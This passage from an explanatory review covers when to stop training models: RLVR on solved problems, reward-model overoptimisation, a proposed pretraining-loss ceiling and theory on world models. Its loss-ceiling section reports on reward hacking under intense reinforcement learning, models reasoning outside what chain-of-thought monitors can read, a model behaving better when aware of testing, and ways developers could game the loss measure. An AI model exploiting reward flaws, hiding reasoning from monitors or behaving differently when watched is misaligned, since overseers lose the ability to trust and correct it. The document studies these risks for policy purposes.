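| Three imaginary answers with zero reward added to the calculation | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Wrong solutions written by the model | 31.53 | 41.22 |

All of the last three methods produce non-zero advantages, but only the complete wrong solutions helped both models. Changing just the final answer penalises correct reasoning. Adding imaginary zeros makes every right answer more likely without showing the model any mistake to avoid. The content of the wrong answers therefore matters as well as the size of the signal.

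Ordinary GRPO also improved the larger model by 3 points, even though the model had passed the eight-out-of-eight screen on every problem. This is probably because a model can pass the screen on problems it does not always solve. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, it will pass the screen on that problem about two times in three and can still make mistakes on it later.

The gains were uneven. On AIME 2025, a hard competition test, the larger model scored lower with the new method (25.5%) than with ordinary GRPO (27.4%). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average improvement over GRPO was only 0.66 points. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues repeatedly looked for newly solved problems during training and added 443 of them by step 80, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22% to 33%.

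Yang and colleagues' approach seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who stop training on problems the model already solves. But Yang and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, so their results do not show whether training on solved problems also reduced the variety of solutions. A developer who wants one reliable answer might train on solved problems, while one who can check hundreds of attempts might leave them out.

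### New abilities or sharper ones

Yue and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to argue that RLVR does not extend what a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports their finding that trained models often remained within the limits of the pretrained model when both had many attempts. On this view, RLVR only makes the model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, concluded instead that long and carefully controlled training can extend those limits.

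Pass@256 combines gains and losses, so a fall in it does not settle the dispute. Chen and colleagues followed problems that the starting model had failed 256 times in a row. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems with no right answers among the eight samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests, which sharpening alone would not obviously produce.

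Even 256 failed attempts do not show that a model was unable to solve a problem. A model with a 0.2% success rate would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Some of the newly solved problems may therefore be ones the model could already solve occasionally, and training made it solve them much more often.

Other evidence for new abilities has similar limits. With correct rewards, Wu and colleagues raised Qwen's accuracy on fresh arithmetic problems above what the starting model achieved with 16 attempts, but 16 is a small number for testing what the starting model could already do. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive in the first few checkpoints and active by the end. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed a model's outputs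 without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two papers examined different features, so both could be right.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on how many groups are likely to contain a success that uses the new behaviour, which researchers can estimate before training. Suppose a run samples 10,000 groups of eight answers. If the new behaviour succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 80 groups will contain such a success. If it succeeds once in a million, the expected number is 0.08, and the run will probably contain none. A longer run samples more groups, so stopping early could prevent a rare behaviour from becoming common. The paper tested one kind of behaviour, switching to a different action after a failure, and its formula did not predict results well for new model sizes.

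The starting model matters at least as much as the length of the run. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%, so starting accuracy did not show how much each checkpoint could improve.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in larger experiments, with models of 3 to 24 billion weights. Reinforcement learning applied directly to most pretrained models left their scores on AIME near zero. Mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the average score across six reasoning tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. One mid-trained model gradually learned to solve problems it had failed at the start of reinforcement learning. Mid-training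 changed over 90% of the weights, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%.

With the usual settings, RLVR therefore seems mostly to make existing solutions more reliable, but it can also add new ones where the model occasionally succeeds by chance. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the much longer runs behind the strongest current systems.

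### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce solutions written by a person or another model. It applies a cross-entropy loss to every token, so even on problems the model already solves, training keeps pushing its output towards the wording of the supplied solution. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and doesn't require a particular route to the right result.

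Chu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that skills learned through reinforcement learning (RL) carried over better to changed versions of a task than skills learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites controlled experiments that support part of this claim. In those experiments, training on mathematics with RL preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on mathematics with SFT.

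Yang and colleagues trained two models on problems the models had already mastered, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, or both. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model slightly lowered the models' average scores, to 27.51 and 35.62, while GRPO raised them. Fine-tuning before GRPO gave worse results than GRPO alone. Fine-tuning might have worked better with different solutions, since these all came from one larger model.

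Reinforcement learning does not always generalise broadly either. The same survey cites one case where improvements on optimisation puzzles came from superficial rules of thumb, and another where reasoning learned through RLVR helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones. The choice of training problems also affected results. Wang and colleagues found that training on the geometry problem raised accuracy on the science test ARC-Easy from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on 1,209 mathematics problems lowered it to 42.2%.

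### Rewards that are only proxies

Developers want many qualities, such as helpfulness, that no program can check. For these, they often train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for quality, and the model being trained can raise that score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained models against a proxy reward model and judged the results with a separate reward model that stood in for human preferences. They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point by how much the probabilities of its answers had changed. As this distance grew, the score from the separate reward model rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

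Suppose that at distance d from the starting model, the proxy score is 4d and the true quality is 4d − d². Both rise at first, but true quality peaks at 4 when d is 2 and falls back to zero when d is 4, where the proxy score is 16. A developer who watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop. Many training methods therefore penalise distance from the starting model, which slows movement away from that model but does not show where true quality peaks.

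Even a program that checks answers provides only a proxy for good reasoning. The sail problem's official answer was 12.8, although the cube root of 2,048 is closer to 12.7, so training rewarded the less accurate number. This small error did little harm. When Wang and colleagues changed the official answer to 4, which the model could learn to give, its best MATH500 score was 57.0%, compared with 74.8% for the original answer. An absurd answer did less damage (64.4%), since the model never guessed it and so could not be rewarded for it. *Checking the Checkers* makes the related point that a model can exploit a flaw in a checking program only if it sometimes produces answers that trigger the flaw.

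The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, whether it comes from a reward model or a program. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that a clear advantage in training reward brought only a marginal advantage on test problems. A better rule is to choose the stopping point using held-out problems and a score that matches how people will use the model. In the OlympiadBench table, the best stopping point is 20 epochs by pass@1, but five epochs or no training at all by pass@256.

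A developer can also stop training on individual problems rather than ending the whole run. Chen and colleagues tested this by ignoring any problem that the model answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts. After 20 epochs, this method scored 37.9% pass@1 and 77.2% pass@256 on OlympiadBench, compared with 38.5% and 73.7% when training continued on every problem. No fixed number of steps is likely to suit all models. The Llama model trained on a single problem was getting worse before step 200, whereas many of the training curves Runwal and colleagues recorded were still rising after several hundred steps.

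## Can a ceiling on prediction loss cap what a model can do?

Developers usually end a training run to save computing power or avoid overfitting. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a stopping rule meant to limit models' abilities. Developers would agree not to train any model below a certain pretraining loss until they could monitor such models well enough. Figures OpenAI and Anthropic have since published suggest that the rule would slow the growth of abilities but not stop it, because much of that growth comes from later stages of training.

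### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on the results of one simple process, training a network to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a good predictor makes a short code possible. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, a suitable code can store that token in 3 bits. In general, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and the average over a text is the cross-entropy loss measured in bits.

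Log-perplexity is the same average with natural logarithms. It measures prediction rather than success at tasks, though Raschka (2026) finds in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it tracks perceived performance surprisingly well.

The middle column below gives values for OpenAI's models, and the last column converts each one into the (geometric) average probability of the correct token, e⁻ᴸ:

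| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 48% |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. A ceiling of 0.70 might therefore prevent important abilities, but no one could list them in advance.

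*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The example milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An industry standard would set the first limit and its milestone.

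draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence that models with a lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. This leaves less for a monitor that reads the reasoning to check. A ceiling on loss could keep more of a model's reasoning visible, even if later training continued to add abilities.

### How soon a limit would take effect

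OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Loss would fall from 0.732, the more exact value for OpenAI's unreleased model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate and nearly a year and a half at the slower rate.

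The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw therefore suggests that the sudden fall was partly OpenAI catching up, but treats this as the default explanation, not an established one. According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

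Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, so a catch-up at OpenAI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own curve in reply to OpenAI. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, lists the values along with scores on a capability index:

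| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because each company used its own data and units. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore do not mean that its models predict better.

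### Equal loss and very different scores

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not capture anything a model learns through reinforcement learning.

The evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI built the original, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version adds many private tests, so *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the index, warns against comparing its scores directly with the public ones. 机器之心 gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

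| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the public index since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. If the two scales are roughly alike, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

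A ceiling of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A lower bound is useful for forecasting, since a model with a very low loss is unlikely to be weak, but capping abilities requires an upper bound.

Loss also fails to track progress over longer periods, since the same fall in loss can come with different gains in index points. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart, which implies that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but 机器之心, reporting on METR's analysis, says its index scores did not speed up as much.

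### Raising the measured loss on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could make a model's loss look worse without making the finished model less capable. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other terms to the training objective, and switching to an objective such as text diffusion, which does not directly minimise next-token cross-entropy. A developer could also let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data.

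In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it can still be extremely capable. A developer could also raise the loss by a smaller amount by adding a meaningless token and training the model to give it a probability of 10% at every position. This would scale all the other probabilities down to 90% of their former values and raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model at 0.66 would measure 0.765. The model would still rank real tokens in the same order, and the developer could block the meaningless token when people use the model.

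An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might not be able to tell whether a badly tuned learning rate was deliberate or a mistake. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by raising it. Lowering a score such as the capability index hurts the developer more, because it has to release a worse product or lie about its results. Still, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number.

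The definition of pretraining creates another loophole. A limit would apply to the loss before later stages of training, but those stages can include more next-token prediction. In the PRISM experiments, for example, mid-training on about 27 billion tokens greatly improved the results of later reinforcement learning. A developer could pretrain down to the limit, record the loss and then continue similar training under another name. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that some developers might move next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage.

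### More effort on reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that if pretraining were capped, developers could take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe, because under intense optimisation models learn to exploit any flaw in how a task gives reward, and Anthropic trains on thousands of such tasks.

Anthropic supports this with scores from an automated audit of four models that entered later training together, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports the scores, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also did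 not vary the amount of reinforcement learning while holding the pretrained model fixed, which would test the claim more directly.

OpenAI's worry about hidden reasoning, by contrast, favors a ceiling, since stronger pretraining makes written reasoning a less complete record. Kaplan accepts this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could, but replies that the models used as monitors also improve with pretraining. Neither company has published a comparison of the two risks, so it is still unclear whether a ceiling would make models easier to oversee.

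### How fast abilities grow at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a ceiling. The data cover 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. The estimate comes from a linear fit of the form

index score = a − b × (log-perplexity of the pretrained model) + c × (release date in years)

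The constant c is how many more points a model scores than one a year older with the same loss. The fitted value of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

Over the same period, the best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year. A rate of 6.9 points a year is 52% of that, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio applied to the leading laboratories, a 20-point gain would take nearly three years under a ceiling instead of the usual year and a half.

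Progress continues because a ceiling fixes only one term of the formula. Pretraining can no longer lower the loss, but better reinforcement learning, better selected data in later stages and longer reasoning before each answer can all still raise the score. Ivanov therefore says that a ceiling could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might do better than 6.9 points a year, since they would move researchers and computing power from pretraining to these other methods.

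But "at most" depends on an assumption. All 19 models date from when developers were still learning how to use reinforcement learning on reasoning, while pretrained models were also improving. If gains from later training run out when the pretrained model no longer improves, progress under a ceiling would fall below the estimate. Experiments with small models give some reason to expect this, since reinforcement learning worked much better from some starting points than from others. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to the leading laboratories' closed models, especially once a ceiling has changed what developers work on.

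The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the fit cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of, say, training that targets the benchmarks in the index. With 19 models, a few unusual ones can shift the estimate. Restricting the analysis to a single laboratory changed the estimate more than other checks did, though 52% stayed within the error bars.

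An average score also doesn't show which abilities improve. Some abilities appear to need a loss below a certain threshold, as in Du and colleagues' experiments with exam questions. A ceiling above that threshold might block such an ability for a long time while the average kept rising because other abilities improved. A ceiling would work best as a cap in this case, but a straight-line fit to the average score cannot detect it.

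### Comparing one laboratory with another

Models can be compared against a shared limit only if their losses are measured in the same unit. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim explains that a direct comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

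Suppose model A splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while model B splits the same text into 1,250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.64. Both have a total loss of 800, so they predict the text equally well, but a rule against losses below 0.70 per token would prohibit only B. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a correction that multiplies B's loss by B's token count and divides by A's, which gives 0.80 for both. The same problem can arise between models from one company, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

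The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI's test data come from its own code, which outsiders cannot inspect. Ord objects that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their general ability rises. Ivanov found that the choice of text mattered little for models with downloadable weights. Mixtures of code, web text and other material gave nearly the same result, although individual datasets agreed less well.

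Publishing a common test set would let every company use it, but would also make the loss easier to manipulate. Developers under a ceiling would be tempted to keep anything resembling the test out of the training data, whereas the concern with ordinary benchmarks is that they train on the test. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to accept independent evaluators working inside the companies. These evaluators could run a secret test set on every model, which would avoid much of this problem.

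### Whether an imperfect limit is better than none

Supporters mostly accept these faults. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, and thezvi argues that companies should publish their models' perplexity even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same family. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties from the original post, including comparing laboratories, advances outside pretraining and perplexity's weak connection to tests that developers can act on.

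Fourth, no one knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the removable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Equal changes in the loss limit might therefore allow very different changes in ability.

A limit on loss does have advantages over a limit on training computation, the main alternative already in law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better training methods let developers reach a lower loss with the same computation, so a limit on loss would cover improvements that a limit on computation misses. Loss also continues to fall after benchmarks saturate, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

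Larsen and colleagues examined a simple version of such a limit, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They conclude that it would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and that it could form part of a wider set of limits. Lorica cites Anthropic's concern that developers could spend the waiting time inventing better training methods. The first model trained after the limit was lifted might then be a more abrupt improvement than if there had been no pause.

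Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score includes the effects of reinforcement learning, so o3 would have scored above GPT-4.5. But a developer can obtain that score only from a model that already has the abilities, so it is better suited to deciding whether to use a model than when to stop training one.

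## Does good performance require general understanding? The theoretical arguments

A network understands a task generally if it solves the task with a rule that also works on inputs unlike its training data. If good performance requires such a rule, a network with adequate accuracy must already have learned one, so stopping training there does little harm. But if a narrower rule can perform equally well, an accuracy threshold may end training before the network learns the general rule.

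### The argument from sufficiency

The argument that a narrow rule is enough has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects only for changes that lower the loss.
2. On data like the training data, a narrow rule is enough for adequate accuracy.
3. So nothing broader needs to form before training stops.

Geirhos and colleagues' classifier, which distinguished stars from moons by their position, fits this description. The first premise is roughly right, but the loss can keep falling after every answer is correct, and gradient descent favours some solutions, such as linear classifiers with wide margins, over others with the same accuracy.

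The best reply is that, even if both premises are true, a network may learn a general rule that the task doesn't require, because the rule is easier to learn or works with smaller weights. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, memorising was enough for perfect training accuracy, yet the rotation method eventually replaced it. The premises therefore imply only that adequate accuracy doesn't guarantee a general rule, and a network whose training stops at that point may still have learned one.

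### Equal accuracy under stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues tested the second premise on practical networks. They distinguish two reasons a network with a good test score might fail in use. Sometimes a shortcut is the best predictor in the training data. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Other times training is underspecified, meaning the intended rule would score as well as the shortcut. Copies of a network that differ only in their random seed should then behave differently on unusual inputs, despite having the same ordinary accuracy.

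D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Average accuracy was 75.9%, which happens to be the MLPerf target for this network. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of pictures. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
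| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its performance on altered ones. This supports the second premise, because ordinary accuracy did not fully determine robustness.

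However, the differences between copies are small compared with the 56-point drop they share. Nearly all the rules ResNet-50 could have learned from this data seem to have been fragile. Training a larger network on more data mattered far more than the choice of seed. The experiment varied the seed but not the training recipe, so it can't show whether longer training would have helped.

The medical results are mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images, and having fewer images from that camera doesn't fully explain the difference. For ten copies of a skin classifier, chance could explain most of the variation within groups of patients with the same skin type. One skin type was an exception (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence because the researchers checked four types.

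### The argument from difficulty

The opposing argument is that the second premise is false for hard tasks. Each new requirement rules out some solutions, so a hard or varied enough task leaves only a few. If only the general rule remains, any network that succeeds must have learned it. In the star-and-moon task, a few training pictures with a star at the top left would have ruled out the position rule.

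In 2024, Cao and Yamins called the first part of this reasoning the contravariance principle. It holds that, for a network of fixed size, harder tasks have more similar solutions. They stated it only informally. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi prove a version that compares two networks layer by layer. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear formula can convert one's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units also match one to one, apart from scale.

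If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, the share of units in the first network's earlier layer that must match units in the second is at least

m(ε)/d

Here d is the number of units in that layer, and m(ε) is the minimum number of units whose nonlinear response must matter for a network of this design to reach a loss of ε. If a task needs 80 such units, at least 80% of the units in a 100-unit layer must match, but the guarantee falls to 8% in a 1,000-unit layer. A second theorem shows that, in networks with little spare capacity, weak alignment at the last layer implies weak alignment at the earlier layers.

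The formula also implies that allowing a higher loss can only reduce m(ε), so a network stopped at a looser target has a weaker guarantee of resembling other networks that reach it. The theorems support the premise that hard tasks leave few solutions, but mainly for networks barely large enough for the task, and practical networks are usually larger. They don't support the premise that the surviving solution is general, because two networks could match unit for unit and both rely on the same shortcut.

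Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a related argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce perception, memory, planning and other abilities, because each helps to earn reward. For example, a squirrel that has to avoid hunger needs to find nuts, store them and remember where they are.

This argument assumes that training keeps pushing the network to earn more reward, and a threshold removes that pressure. An ability that would earn reward can also be too hard for training to find. For instance, Chou and Hoang's networks could fail to learn the true odd-or-even rule even when the shortcut was useless.

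### Whether separate networks become alike

If hard tasks leave few solutions, networks trained separately should become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they do. As vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same items as similar. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text might both place a cat closer to a dog than to a truck, for example. Huh and colleagues suggest that these models are all converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

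*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes how much of this similarity is real. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, similarity scores can rise by chance when models are larger or when a comparison searches through many layers. To correct for this, researchers shuffle the items in one model so they no longer match those in the other, then measure how much similarity remains. After this correction, scores based on each item's nearest neighbours still rose with model size, but scores based on the overall arrangement of items mostly did not. Larger models are therefore more alike in which items they place near each other, but not clearly in how far apart they place them.

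Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may remove a real trend, because it applies to the highest score over many layers. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

Models can also represent inputs similarly but use those representations differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Their representations were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. On one standard measure, untrained models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. The evidence supports partial convergence in how models represent inputs, but not a shared general method for solving problems.

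### A theorem about agents with long-term goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some kinds of good performance do require knowledge of the environment. If an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach goals, does well enough on varied goals with many steps, an observer can recover a world model from its choices. A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

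The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in;
- every state is reachable from every other, the agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities never change;
- the agent always makes the same choice when its history and goal are the same;
- for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

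The number n is called the goal depth. The number δ, a form of regret, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, this agent must reach it at least 40% of the time.

The proof recovers each probability from the agent's choices between pairs of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time:

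1. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can go left first, and then the door must open at most k times in the next 100 pulls. Or it can go right first, and then the door must open more than k times.
2. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely.
3. The researcher repeats this for every k from 0 to 100. The best possible agent goes right when k is small and switches to left when k is about 30, so the estimated probability is about 30/100.

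An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it can choose a bet that is half as likely to succeed as the other. But the two bets' chances of success are within a factor of two only when k is near 30, so the agent still switches between about 28 and 32.

In general, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, this gives:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
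|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

The first row gives no information, because a guess of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the truth. Increasing the goal depth makes the estimate much better, even for an agent that usually fails. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent might not distinguish the event from an impossible one.

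The theorem does not apply to agents with only one-step goals. To reach a goal in the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover any information about an individual probability from the choices of even a perfect one-step agent.

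### What the theorem implies for a performance threshold

The theorem depends on what an agent can do and makes no assumption about how long it trained. If a developer stops training once an agent passes a threshold covering varied goals with many steps, the agent already has a world model, even if the required success rate is modest. Passing a threshold that covers only one-step tasks does not guarantee a world model, however high the score. The range of goals tested therefore matters more than the success rate required.

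The assumption that the agent has some competence at every goal is the hardest to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls it unrealistic, because an agent may know some parts of its environment well and others hardly at all. An average score would hide this gap, and it can go unnoticed until a long plan depends on a step the agent doesn't know.

An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that the conclusion can hold even when this assumption is false. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a tiny environment.

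Other assumptions are easier to remove. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. The proof for partly random agents requires δ to be below 0.5. Cifuentes also showed that the result holds when agents are competent at a much smaller set of goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent its task. Without that assumption, the agent's memory has to hold the information about its environment.

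The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. It also doesn't cover changes to the environment itself, and Richens and colleagues say that handling these requires additional knowledge of causes.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the underlying law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new systems.

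Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned to predict orbits by this law should need little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

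Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law.

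Part of this test may be unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the planet's path hardly does, so it may be impossible to infer the strength of the force from positions alone. That doesn't explain why the transformer also failed to learn how the force changes along a single orbit.

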